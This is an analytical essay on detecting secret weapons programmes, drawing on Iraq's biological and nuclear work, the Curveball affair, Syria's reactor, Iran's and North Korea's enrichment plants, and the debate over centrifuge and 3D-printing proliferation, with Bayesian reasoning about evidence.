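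The key evidence against Iraq's account was a set of orders for growth medium, the nutrient mixture on which laboratories grow bacteria. UNSCOM asked supplier countries for their records and learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of it in 1988. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals, which use small amounts to diagnose infections. In April 1995 UNSCOM reported to the Security Council that Iraqi hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year. At that rate the 1988 imports would have lasted nearly 200 years, although growth medium spoils after about five.

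The packaging was also inconsistent with hospital use. Hospital laboratories buy growth medium in small containers because it spoils once opened, but Iraq had ordered large drums. About 17 tonnes of the medium was missing. Iraq said it had sent this material to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it in 1991.

UNSCOM had in effect drawn up a material balance, like the ones nuclear inspectors use. Iraq's imports were about 200 times its stated needs, and no plausible mistake in the hospital figures could have explained the difference.

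The balance left Iraq without a believable explanation for the missing medium, though it still did not prove that Iraq had made a weapon or even used the medium at Al Hakam. On 1 July 1995 the government admitted producing biological agents at the plant. It continued to deny putting them into weapons until August, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

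The method worked because Iraq was building an arsenal and had bought its growth medium abroad in bulk. A programme that needed only a few kilograms of agent, or a country that made its own medium, would leave a much smaller discrepancy, perhaps one that an analyst could not distinguish from ordinary trade.

### The BACUS experiment

The US government has tested whether outsiders could notice a plant that small. In the late 1990s the Defense Threat Reduction Agency set up a small plant in a disused recreation hall at the Nevada Test Site. Its staff bought ordinary commercial equipment and grew harmless soil bacteria as stand-ins for anthrax. They ran the plant in November 1999 and August 2000. The project was called BACUS, which stood for something close to "biotechnology activity characterised by unusual signatures", though published accounts differ on the exact words.

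The public knows that a small team built and ran such a plant cheaply, but not whether anyone could detect it. In AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory*, Linda Ritchie, an Army major who spoke for the agency, said the tests looked for changes that might give the activity away. She would not say what those changes were or whether there had been any, because that information was classified.

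The sources are limited. AlterNet ran a light-hearted magazine piece, but its reporter saw the laboratory and interviewed a named official about a year after the last trial. GlobalSecurity.org's *Nevada Test Site* is an undated page that relies on reports by The New York Times and ABC News. It describes the project as a target for sensors on the ground, in aircraft and in space, but says the public cannot know whether those sensors worked. AlterNet puts the project's cost at $1.6 million, while *Nevada Test Site* puts it at about $1 million.

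*Nevada Test Site* identifies the building by comparing television footage with a public satellite image from 1998. This was not a test of detection, because the site and the building's appearance were already known and the image predates both trials.

BACUS therefore supports only the conclusion that a small plant need not be expensive or look unusual to a visitor. AlterNet's reporter found it no fancier than a standard biology laboratory. The detection result is classified, so the experiment cannot be cited as proof that such plants are undetectable or that American sensors can find them. A test on a single building in an empty, guarded desert would also reveal little about how sensors would perform in a city, where they would have to distinguish a plant from hospitals, breweries and universities.

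### Whether biological inspections could work

Governments have argued since the 1980s about whether to give the Biological Weapons Convention an inspectorate. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year about relevant laboratories and disease outbreaks, and in 1991 they widened the exchange. Taking part was voluntary in practice, and by 1993 fewer than half of the members had ever done so. Several countries wanted a binding agreement that would require states to declare their relevant plants, accept routine inspections of them and allow challenge inspections elsewhere.

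The George H. W. Bush administration opposed inspections for biological weapons plants. It argued that these plants have no distinctive signatures, so inspectors would miss secret ones and create false confidence by reporting that they had found nothing. It also feared that foreign inspectors would steal government and commercial secrets.

Supporters did not claim that inspectors would find secret plants by themselves. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that American officials used "verification" to mean a high probability of detecting violations, while supporters used it to mean everything a government could learn from inspections, intelligence and other sources together. A government with a tip from a defector would have a legal way to get inspectors into a plant, and might not have to reveal its source. Inspections of declared plants would also push a cheating state into building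 secret ones, which would be more expensive and riskier.

The Office thought that the real disagreement was over whether uncertainty would do more harm to the verifier or to the violator. A simple calculation shows how both sides could have a point. Suppose that a government thinks there is a 10% chance that another state is cheating, and that an annual inspection would catch a cheat 20% of the time. After one clean inspection the probability of cheating should fall only slightly:

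(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 8%

A government that treated this result as proof of compliance would make the mistake the Bush administration feared. The same inspections could still deter a cheating state. If it faces a 20% risk of being caught each year, independent of the year before, its chance of being caught within five years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, which might well deter it. But the risk may not be independent. Inspectors could miss a secret plant every year if they have no reason to visit it, and routine inspections would then deter cheating only at declared sites.

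False confidence depends partly on how governments read the reports. An inspectorate could reduce it by publishing how likely its inspections are to detect a violation, although a government that wants good news may ignore the figure.

The worry about trade secrets applies especially to biology. The United States accepted intrusive inspections under the chemical convention after deciding that companies could tolerate them, but the Office cautioned that biology might require different inspections, so the question remained open there. A drug company's most valuable secret may be the microbe it has bred to make its product, and a swab could carry a living copy out of the building. Inspectors could test only for listed pathogens, much as the OPCW's software reports only listed chemicals, but they would then miss anything not on the list.

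In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts assessed 21 possible measures for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, on site and off, and found that some might work better in combination. Negotiations on a binding agreement began in 1995 and ended in July 2001, when the United States, by then under George W. Bush, rejected the draft for much the same reasons as before. In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group whose subjects include verification.

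Al Hakam partly supports each side. Inspectors visited the weapons plant in 1991 and for nearly four years could not show what it was, as opponents would have predicted. Yet Iraq confessed because UNSCOM could keep returning, demand records and ask again. UNSCOM also had powers that no treaty inspectorate is likely to get, because Iraq had just lost a war and was under heavy sanctions.

The Soviet Union is a better example of what access adds in ordinary diplomacy. It ran a huge biological weapons programme for nearly two decades after signing the convention, much of it inside an organisation that claimed to make medicines. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In January 1991 American and British experts visited several of the sites and left convinced that it was real, although their hosts denied it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin,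 acknowledged it in 1992. The experts could not have found the programme without Pasechnik, but the visits let two governments check his account for themselves, which is roughly what supporters wanted an inspectorate to do.

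## Weighing the evidence: hits, misses and false alarms

Two pieces of evidence make a much stronger case together if they would be wrong for different reasons, as with Pasechnik's account and the visits to Soviet laboratories. If both rest on the same witness or the same assumption, the second adds little. Analysts can calculate the difference with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

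### Adding up independent signs

Suppose that a country has 10,000 similar industrial buildings and that one of them is a secret weapons plant. A test gives a positive result for 90% of secret plants and, wrongly, for 1% of other buildings. The rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds after a positive result = odds before × (chance of a positive from a secret plant ÷ chance of a positive from an ordinary building)

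For any one building, the odds start at 1 to 9,999. A positive result multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.01, or 90. That makes them 90 to 9,999, which is a probability of just under 1%. If the verifier has other tests with the same error rates, and their mistakes are unrelated, each further positive multiplies the odds by 90 again:

| Positive results | Ordinary buildings still under suspicion | Chance that the real plant is still under suspicion | Probability that a suspected building is the plant |
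|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,999 | 100% | 0.01% |
| One | about 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
| Two | about 1 | 81% | 45% |
| Three | about 0.01 | 73% | 99% |

A verifier who waits for three positives will almost never accuse the wrong building, but has a 27% chance of missing the plant. After two positives, an accusation is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. That is enough to justify a visit to take swipe samples, but not enough to justify an air strike.

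Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the probability that a site with one positive result is a weapons plant to about 8%, while detecting every plant without reducing false alarms would leave it at about 1%.

The starting odds matter just as much. If a reliable tip narrows the search to ten buildings, a single positive gives a probability of about 91% that the flagged building is the one sought. The National Research Council made a similar point about material accounts, where a suspicious shortfall counts for much more when other evidence already suggests the state is cheating. The verifier must then not count that other evidence twice.

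A negative result also changes the odds, multiplying them by 0.10 ÷ 0.99, or about a tenth. For a building with two positives, one negative therefore lowers the probability from 45% to about 8%.

### When the signs share a source

Suppose the first test is a thermal image and the second is a check for a snow-free roof. Both respond to heat, so a warm workshop that causes a false alarm on one will often cause one on the other. If half of the ordinary buildings that cause a false alarm on the first test also cause one on the second, the second positive multiplies the odds by only 0.90 ÷ 0.50, or 1.8. The probability then rises from 0.9% to 1.6%, rather than to the 45% it would reach if the tests were independent.

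Informants can cause the same problem, because one person may supply dozens of reports. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an informant is inventing a story and would tell it whether or not the weapons existed. That person's reports, however many there are, can multiply the odds that the weapons exist by at most 1 ÷ 0.10, or ten.

American intelligence made this mistake over Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories. Before the 2003 invasion it reported that Iraq could make biological weapons in units mounted on lorries and railway wagons. Most of the story came from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, whom the National Security Archive (2007) identifies as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. He was an informant for a foreign intelligence service, which gave American officials almost no access to him. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 of his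 reports.

In October 2002 a formal intelligence estimate attributed the finding to multiple sources. These were Curveball and three others, who had each supplied a single report. American officials had declared one of the three a fabricator that May, but his report stayed in use because nobody had withdrawn it. Another recanted a year after the estimate. Policymakers therefore believed that several witnesses supported the finding, although it depended almost entirely on Curveball.

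Analysts also explained away evidence against the story. In 2001, two foreign intelligence services noticed that satellite images of one site showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the vehicles took. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. They also took years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden. This reasoning was mistaken, because finding a laboratory could raise the probability that they existed only if failing to find one lowered it.

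Soldiers found two suspicious trailers after the invasion. Curveball identified parts of them from photographs, so the apparent physical confirmation again depended on him. Investigators later concluded that the trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen.

The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched for banned weapons after the war, tested Curveball's account against independent evidence. It traced nearly 90 people who might have been involved and questioned more than 60, none of whom supported the story. At one seed-processing plant, which its teams visited six times, he had described vehicle entrances at the ends of a warehouse. The teams found continuous sheet metal there, with no trace of doors, and block walls that would have kept vehicles out. At another site, the doorways were too low for the lorries he had described.

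The group did not rule out that the laboratories had existed. Looters had wrecked one of the sites, and new staff at others knew nothing of their history. The group also found that Curveball had had access to Iraq's earlier biological programme and to the seed-processing project. An informant can be right about many background details and still be wrong about the main claim, so checking those details does not test the claim.

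### Five plants and how they came to light

Real plants are a harsher test of the methods than an imaginary country with 10,000 buildings. The periods below run from the start of work to public exposure, and some of the starting dates are approximate:

| Plant | Time out of public view | What exposed it | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment | 9 years, 1982–1991 | Inspections after a war, a defector, dust samples and photographs of moving equipment | Routine inspections; satellite images, which analysts misread |
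| Syria's reactor | About 6 years, 2001–2007 | Intelligence, including photographs from inside | Heat detection, because the reactor never ran |
| Natanz, Iran | Perhaps 2 years, to 2002 | An opposition group | Inspections of declared sites |
| Fordow, Iran | At least 3 years, to 2009 | Western intelligence agencies | Commercial images, which nobody had reason to study |
| Centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, North Korea | Up to 19 months, 2009–2010 | North Korea, which showed it to visitors | Satellite images and purchase records |

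As far as the public record shows, nobody found any of the five by sampling air or water from a distance. Dust samples were valuable in Iraq, but only once inspectors were on site.

### Iraq's forgotten method

Electromagnetic enrichment separates uranium isotopes by bending a beam of charged atoms in a magnetic field. The United States used it during the Second World War and then abandoned it because it wasted so much energy. Iraq took it up at its Tuwaitha research centre in 1982, according to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* by Davis and Kay, who both took part in the 1991 inspections.

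IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year. Thorne (1992) recalled in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the areas they inspected covered little more than a quarter of the site. They therefore visited the right site regularly without ever seeing the relevant buildings.

Hardly any outsiders were looking for this method. Davis and Kay call that a major error by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. If an analyst gives a possibility a starting probability of zero, no evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

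The production plant at Tarmiya, 45 km north of Baghdad, was big enough to see, but during the 1991 war analysts took it for a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. An American aircraft diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. Analysts learned more from this reaction than from the building itself, and heavy bombing followed.

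Iraq had stripped the site by the time inspectors arrived in May 1991, but it could not so easily remove the power supply, which included a 175 MW substation. Iraq said the plant had made electrical transformers, but Thorne reports that the huge electrical load did not fit that account.

Other evidence followed within weeks. A defector said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a vast electromagnetic project. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which turned out to be magnets, near Tuwaitha just after the inspectors had left. Veterans of the wartime American project helped interpret pictures of Tarmiya.

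Laboratories found extremely depleted uranium in the samples. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, only electromagnetic or laser separation could have produced it. Experts still took some time to accept that Iraq had chosen a technique as old and inefficient as electromagnetic separation.

On 28 June the inspectors arrived at a military camp without warning. Guards kept them out but let some climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 lorries leaving by the back. Two inspectors drove round the camp and photographed the convoy, although Iraqi security men fired at the team. On 7 July Iraq declared its enrichment work, along with nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

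This case was strong because an error in one piece of evidence was unlikely to affect the others. The defector might have been lying, but he had no control over the isotopes in a dust sample or the size of a substation. Individual pieces of evidence could still be wrong. A scientist from an American national laboratory apparently carried particles from his workplace to several Iraqi sites, which produced false readings until analysts worked out the cause.

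Davis and Kay estimated that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. With the illustrative one in 1,000 chance per person per year used earlier, someone would almost certainly have exposed it within months. Yet the defector who explained the electromagnetic project came forward only after Iraq had lost a war. The chance of a useful leak can evidently be far lower in a frightened and closed society.

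### Syria's reactor and the uranium behind the walls

When the National Research Council judged in 2005 that a state could not practically hide plutonium production, Syria was already building a reactor in its eastern province of Deir al-Zor. American officials later said construction had begun in 2001. The unfinished reactor produced no heat to detect.

American analysts had seen the building in satellite images but could not tell its purpose until they obtained photographs of the interior. Israel bombed it in September 2007, which ended the project but made it harder to investigate. Syria then cleared the site and obstructed inspectors. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes Grossi as saying it was "very possible" that the Syrian authorities had also set off explosions there to hinder an investigation.

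The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and its board found Syria in breach of its obligations. Little more emerged until 2024, when inspectors took samples from three locations connected with the reactor. They found processed uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). Farrey (2026), in a British statement to the board titled *Syria*, said the questions had been outstanding for 15 years.

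Most of the answers came from Syria's new government, which told the IAEA in a letter of 17 July 2026 about a hidden store of nuclear material. Liechtenstein (2026) reported in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* that inspectors had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach it.

Before the IAEA published its findings, American officials had said the material was yellowcake (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). Inspectors instead verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). The correction matters because yellowcake is the starting point for many nuclear activities, while finished fuel rods are made for use in a reactor.

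The IAEA also established that Syria had made the fuel in an undeclared plant of its own. Zappei (2026), in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, reported that excavation at Deir al-Zor uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor, and that the agency confirmed its earlier view that the design used gas cooling and graphite. Inspectors saw no nuclear material at two other sites they visited in August, but in September they were still waiting for sample results.

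The National Research Council assumed that a reactor of this general type needs about a tonne of natural uranium for each kilogram of weapons-grade plutonium. At that rate, using up the 55 tonnes of fuel could have yielded roughly 55 kg of plutonium, or nearly seven significant quantities. The IAEA could not verify that fuel until almost 19 years after the bombing, and then only because Syria told it where to look.

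### Natanz, Fordow and the hall at Yongbyon

In August 2002, the Iranian opposition group named Natanz as a location for a programme that many people already suspected. The National Research Council notes that evidence of secret centrifuge work in Iran had begun to appear in public by 1995. Outside analysts then found the site in commercial satellite images, and IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003. The images and the visit were good checks on the group's claim because neither relied on its informants.

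In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had informed the IAEA four days earlier, probably because it had realised the plant had been discovered. Western intelligence agencies had been watching the site for several years, and inspectors visited that October, well before the plant began enriching uranium.

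The IAEA later obtained commercial images that showed construction at Fordow between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Anyone could have bought these images, but tunnelling at a military site has many possible purposes. A plant is much easier to recognise in old images once its location is known, so successes of this kind exaggerate how well a blind search would have done.

North Korea's centrifuge hall was the clearest miss. The North Koreans told Hecker they had begun building it in April 2009, the month they expelled the IAEA's inspectors. Satellites passed over Yongbyon regularly, but the machines were inside an existing building and needed little power. For years, foreign purchases had pointed to an enrichment programme without showing where the centrifuges would go.

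Hecker doubted that North Korea could have installed 2,000 centrifuges so quickly without practising somewhere else. His visit revealed one plant and gave good reason to suspect a second, for which Kangson is now the most likely candidate.

### The programmes that nobody can count

In 2005 the National Research Council reviewed the history of American intelligence and found that in "every known case" the United States had learned of a nuclear weapons effort relatively early and well before the country pursuing it had a bomb. It judged that a future secret programme would very likely be detected early.

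Much of the record is impressive. American intelligence had identified the main Soviet production sites by 1948, a year before the first Soviet test. It photographed Israel's Dimona site during construction in the late 1950s and identified Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta long before Pakistan could build a weapon.

Estimates of timing and output were less reliable. In 1962 analysts suspected that China's plant at Lanzhou was for enrichment but thought it could not produce weapons-grade uranium before 1965. In 1964 China exploded a bomb made with uranium from Lanzhou. India's test in 1974 came as a surprise, although its nuclear facilities were well known. Some detections also depended on other countries. In 1977 a Soviet satellite discovered South Africa's apparent test site, and Moscow told Washington.

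A list of known cases leaves out every programme that nobody discovered. If five states had secretly worked on a bomb and given up unnoticed, the detection record would still look perfect.

The Council's list covers 16 countries, including six that abandoned their efforts. Even if these were a random sample of all programmes, detecting all 16 would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 83%, at the 95% confidence level. They are not a random sample, so the true rate could be lower.

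A fairer test is whether intelligence agencies already knew of programmes that later came to light in some other way. South Africa disclosed its own programme, Iraq's was exposed after it lost a war, and Libya opened its files. The United States had already suspected all three. But three out of three is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, and Libya is a doubtful case because intelligence work helped to bring about its disclosure. Syria, which came after the Council's report, fits only part of the finding. The United States identified the reactor before it had made any plutonium, but not early, since the reactor was almost complete.

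The objection has limits, because a state that wants its bombs to deter anyone must eventually let others know about them, and a large production complex has to stay hidden for decades. No country has yet revealed an arsenal that took the whole world by surprise. The programmes missing from the list were therefore probably small, brief or unfinished. That is somewhat reassuring about the past, but less so about a future in which a small plant might be enough.

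The Council's record also includes hits but not false alarms. Both are needed to judge an agency's accuracy, because an agency that suspected every government would never miss a programme. American agencies raised false alarms about the tunnels at Kumchang-ni in 1998 and about a revived Iraqi nuclear programme in 2002, the latter partly because of the aluminium tubes.

### One plant or all of them

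The Council's conclusion was mainly about discovering that a programme exists, which is much easier than finding every part of it. If a state has five secret plants and a verifier has a 70% chance of finding each, independently of the others, the verifier has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.3⁵) of finding at least one but only about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of finding all five.

This explains how Iraq can appear as a success in the Council's history and a serious failure in Davis and Kay's. Governments had suspected Iraq since the late 1970s and bombed some of the right buildings in 1991. But that September, the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) listed parts of the programme that outsiders had not known about before the war, including machine tools for making centrifuges, which inspectors had yet to find.

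Davis and Kay suspected that a centrifuge site was also still missing, because the materials Iraq admitted importing were far more sophisticated than the centrifuges it handed over. Iraq confirmed their suspicion in 1995, when it acknowledged after years of denial that its centrifuge work had been centred at Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad.

One discovery may be enough to raise the alarm and justify inspections. Confirming that a state has given up everything is a much larger task. In Iran, for example, inspectors still cannot locate a plant the government has declared.

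South Africa came closest to a complete answer. After it disclosed its programme, the IAEA used the enrichment plant's operating records to recalculate the plant's daily output and compared the total with the HEU in storage. The official accounts at first seemed to leave some uranium-235 unexplained, but measurements showed that the depleted uranium contained substantially more of it than recorded. The remaining uncertainty was less than 25 kg of HEU, or about 5% of the declared stock. Although the government cooperated fully and had built only six bombs, the inspectors could not rule out a hidden quantity close to one bomb's worth by the IAEA's measure.

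## Whether smaller equipment and 3D printing hide production

Every secret nuclear plant described so far used methods engineers had worked out by the 1970s. Newer equipment might make such plants even smaller, or let a state make parts it would once have had to buy. Verifiers already faced one such change when gas centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion, and some officials foresaw the consequences more than 60 years ago.

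### The centrifuge as a precedent

In 1960 the US Atomic Energy Commission studied whether centrifuges would help more countries build a bomb. The declassified studies appear in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). One contractor, Union Carbide, concluded that "it would not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant that could supply a few weapons. The plant would fit in a modest building and use about 4 MW, while a diffusion plant needed hundreds of megawatts or more. Union Carbide expected the centrifuge plant to be hard to detect, especially in an industrial country.

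If anything, this forecast understated the change. Oak Ridge's diffusion plant employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak. Kemp writes in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* that by the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that produced enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and by 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. Those figures cover only the enrichment plant. A state also has to convert the uranium and make the weapon, and even South Africa's small programme employed up to 300 people at once.

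Union Carbide was less certain how long a country would need to start production. In 1964 it revised its estimates, mostly upwards:

| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate | 1964 estimate, with knowledge of American work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany or Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate, such as Israel or Brazil | 6.5 years | about 9 years | about 7 years |
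| Non-industrial, such as Cuba or Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | Not possible alone | about 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

By these estimates, knowing about another country's work could save two or three years. A Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people was even faster, running a group of connected centrifuges within 15 months. But its speed is weak evidence of what an isolated country could do, because the team started from a Soviet design that the Austrian scientist Gernot Zippe had recreated in the United States.

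The Commission's staff recommended safeguards on exported centrifuges, controls on the uranium trade and secrecy about the latest designs. These measures were meant to control what a programme had to obtain, whether or not anyone could see the plant. Later cases support this approach, because as far as the public record shows, Natanz, Fordow and Libya's plans were not discovered through heat.

### Kemp's case for turning to motives

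In 2014 Kemp argued that even controls on technology were no longer enough. Kemp relied on three premises:

1. Nearly every state can build a basic centrifuge of the kind developed in the 1960s.
2. It can do so without foreign help and without materials that exporters could control.
3. A secret centrifuge programme is enormously difficult to detect.

If all three are true, a determined government can make bomb material whatever its suppliers do, and may well finish before anyone notices. Kemp therefore thought policy might have to concentrate on why states want nuclear weapons. He did not propose abolishing controls. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA who broadly agrees with Kemp, explains in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that Kemp still expected controls to slow programmes down and make high-performance centrifuges harder to build.

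Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, is more optimistic. He argued in a 2025 essay that centrifuge technology had been hard to absorb, and that its spread through the Khan network had slowed programmes and helped to expose them.

### Could most states build a centrifuge?

Kemp's evidence is mainly historical. He studied about 20 national programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He concluded that the technical barrier had disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing surpassed what a simple centrifuge requires. Jenkins reports that 13 of the 20 countries built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives a slightly different count from the same article, with 14 countries succeeding with resources that "many or most of today's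 developing countries" could arguably gather.

Montgomery replies that a blueprint leaves out tacit knowledge, the practical skill acquired only by doing a job. Khan's plans were for a machine that Urenco had abandoned, and they did not explain why its designers had chosen particular materials or tolerances. Iran recognised that the design was poor, but it could not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009, some 22 years after it received its first parts. Khan said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how.

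This is good evidence about states that bought a difficult design, but weaker evidence against Kemp, who was writing about simple centrifuges developed domestically. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that such machines took a third as long to develop as Pakistan's.

Kemp and Montgomery disagree mainly about which governments are likely to seek nuclear weapons. Kemp accepts that a state must know how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq did not, but he expects a lack of this skill to stop only a small subset of future proliferators. Montgomery cites research suggesting that personal dictatorships seek nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often, because they manage the work badly. If so, the states most likely to try are also among the least likely to succeed, and poor management may stop more proliferators than Kemp expects.

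The historical record doesn't settle the dispute over whether a country needs a strong engineering industry to build centrifuges. The countries that developed them independently include Italy and Sweden, whose engineering industries were far stronger than those of most developing countries. But North Korea, a poor and isolated dictatorship, mastered one of Khan's more demanding designs.

### Could they build one without imports?

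The programmes that have caused the most alarm relied heavily on foreign goods. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* lists Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea as states that could not make centrifuges unaided and turned to illicit or questionable purchases. But a state may buy abroad without needing to. Montgomery thinks Khan's customers wanted shortcuts, partly because they lacked confidence in their own industries. A more patient government, or one that had studied their mistakes, might buy less abroad.

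Arms Control Wonk (2013) used a North Korean patent and photographs of a factory to argue that the country had an underground production line for thin-walled metal components, possibly including centrifuge rotors. The line apparently started from raw steel. The article also mentioned an unpublished analysis suggesting that North Korea could make its own maraging steel, although Hecker had seen no evidence in 2010 that it could produce such strong alloys. This evidence doesn't prove that the factory made rotors, but domestic steel production might explain why nobody found orders for the steel.

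American analysts were badly placed to notice such a shift. According to MIT News, they assumed that North Korea could not organise advanced engineering research at home, so they relied largely on counting the imports they observed. With that method, an analyst could easily mistake growing self-sufficiency for a lack of progress.

North Korea is an imperfect example of what Kemp described, because it began with sample centrifuges from Pakistan. It supports the narrower claim that a state can stop depending on foreign suppliers once it has learned enough from them.

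Iran's experience also casts doubt on whether controls can at least limit states to inefficient machines. According to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges*, the advanced centrifuges enriching uranium at Iran's declared sites began to outnumber its old IR-1s in early 2025. Iran Watch points out that nobody can reverse the knowledge Iran gained by developing them.

### Would a hidden programme stay hidden?

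Montgomery's best evidence that production can be detected is that the Khan network's customers used the same parts. He adds that knowledge of the machines later helped governments sabotage Iran's enrichment.

That evidence depends on imports. If a state makes its own parts to its own design, an intelligence agency has no shared supplier to infiltrate and no earlier customer whose purchases reveal what to look for. Montgomery's case for detection is therefore strong for programmes like Libya's and much weaker for the kind that worried Kemp.

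Montgomery also hopes satellites and artificial intelligence will help, but has reservations. Some early attempts to find weapons-related activity by applying machine learning to news articles missed known proliferation risks. Other governments can also learn from each published success with satellite images which kinds of facility are easy to find.

More generally, he expects governments to close each new route to the bomb, as they did when they tightened export controls after discovering Iraq's programme and the Khan network. But those responses came late, which is a problem for verifiers. By then, Iraq's electromagnetic programme had been running for nine years, and Khan had been supplying customers for well over a decade.

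Detection remains just as important if Kemp's conclusion is right, because the chance of being caught affects a government's motives. Jenkins suspects that states keep to the NPT partly because latecomers cannot be sure of getting a bomb "unscathed". A state that expects to be exposed halfway through and then face sanctions or air strikes has less reason to begin. Even a modest chance of detection can therefore support the political approach that Kemp prefers.

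### What 3D printing would and would not hide

Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, builds parts layer by layer from a digital file. If a state printed some of its centrifuge parts, the effect would vary from one trace to another:

| Trace | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Scrap metal from machining | Much less |
| Orders for finished parts, such as tubes | Fewer, or none |
| Goods crossing borders | Fewer, because a design can travel as a file |
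| Orders for printers and special metal powders | New |
| Uranium feed and depleted uranium | No change |
| Heat and electricity in the enrichment plant | No change, if the machines work as well |
| Uranium dust inside the plant | No change |

Losing scrap as a signature would make little difference to verifiers. Montgomery says scrap matters mainly when a weapon's core is being shaped, and outsiders are unlikely to discover a programme at that stage anyway. He considers printing a core from bomb material clearly out of reach for now, although American weapons laboratories have reported some success with powders that include a uranium alloy.

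The drop in orders for parts is more serious. At about 100 parts per centrifuge, as in Libya's order, even a plant with 1,000 machines needs around 100,000 parts. If buying them takes 20 foreign orders and an intelligence agency has a 5% chance of noticing each, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of noticing at least one. If printing cut the number of orders to four, the chance would fall to 19%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why purchases have been such a good source for analysts, who get many chances to notice a programme that buys everything.

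Montgomery thinks orders for powders could make up for some of the loss. If a state can't produce its own maraging steel powder, an order for it might serve as a warning, much as orders for aluminium tubes once did. In the example, if the agency had a 20% chance of noticing each of the four powder orders, its overall chance would recover to 59%.

However, analysts can notice an order and still misjudge its purpose. The CIA could compare the diameter and thickness of Iraq's aluminium tubes with those of known centrifuges and rockets, yet it wrongly concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. Powder gives analysts no such dimensions to compare, and companies also use maraging steel powder to make moulds and tools. A powder order is therefore probably a weaker clue than a tube order, unless the buyer has no plausible civilian use for the material.

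According to Montgomery, samples of tubes that North Korea gave the US government carried traces of HEU, even though American experts found that the consignment had not been used in centrifuges. Printed parts could also pick up traces of HEU, but someone would have to obtain one to test it.

The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Fourth Session* (2022) includes a briefing by Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who said that printing parts from digital files can move production to the end user, leaving customs officers fewer chances to stop suspicious goods. But if an intelligence agency intercepts a file, it gets the exact shape of the part, which is far better evidence of the buyer's intentions than a delivery of metal.

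### The argument from heat

Montgomery also argues that printing would not hide a plant, because a building full of printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as one full of conventional centrifuges. This is correct, since the heat comes from running the centrifuges, however they were made. The plant would also take in the same amount of uranium.

But the heat was small to begin with, perhaps as little as 30 kW for a plant that makes one significant quantity a year. Montgomery's argument shows that printing would not make the plant harder to see from orbit, but it gives no reason to think that anyone would see it at all.

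He cites Kangson as a site that analysts probably discovered by its heat. But Lewis's team started from a place name that US intelligence had supplied, and the snow-free roof only strengthened existing suspicions about the site.

### How far printing has come

For now, technical problems probably limit printing more than inspections do. Montgomery cites an assessment for the German parliament that listed slow production, difficulty with large components, manual work before and after printing, and gaps in knowledge about how printed parts behave. The last problem is serious for centrifuges, whose rotors need material that can withstand very high speeds. Printing also requires much tacit knowledge, so a weak programme would still face the difficulties that Khan's customers had.

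Most published assessments that 3D printing poses little nuclear risk are old. The Stanley Center (2019) reported that American and European experts at a workshop judged the risk to be low, partly because there was little data on whether any country had used printing in its nuclear production. A lack of data is a poor reason for confidence about secret programmes. Montgomery's statement that there is no evidence of increased risk is based on a 2017 study.

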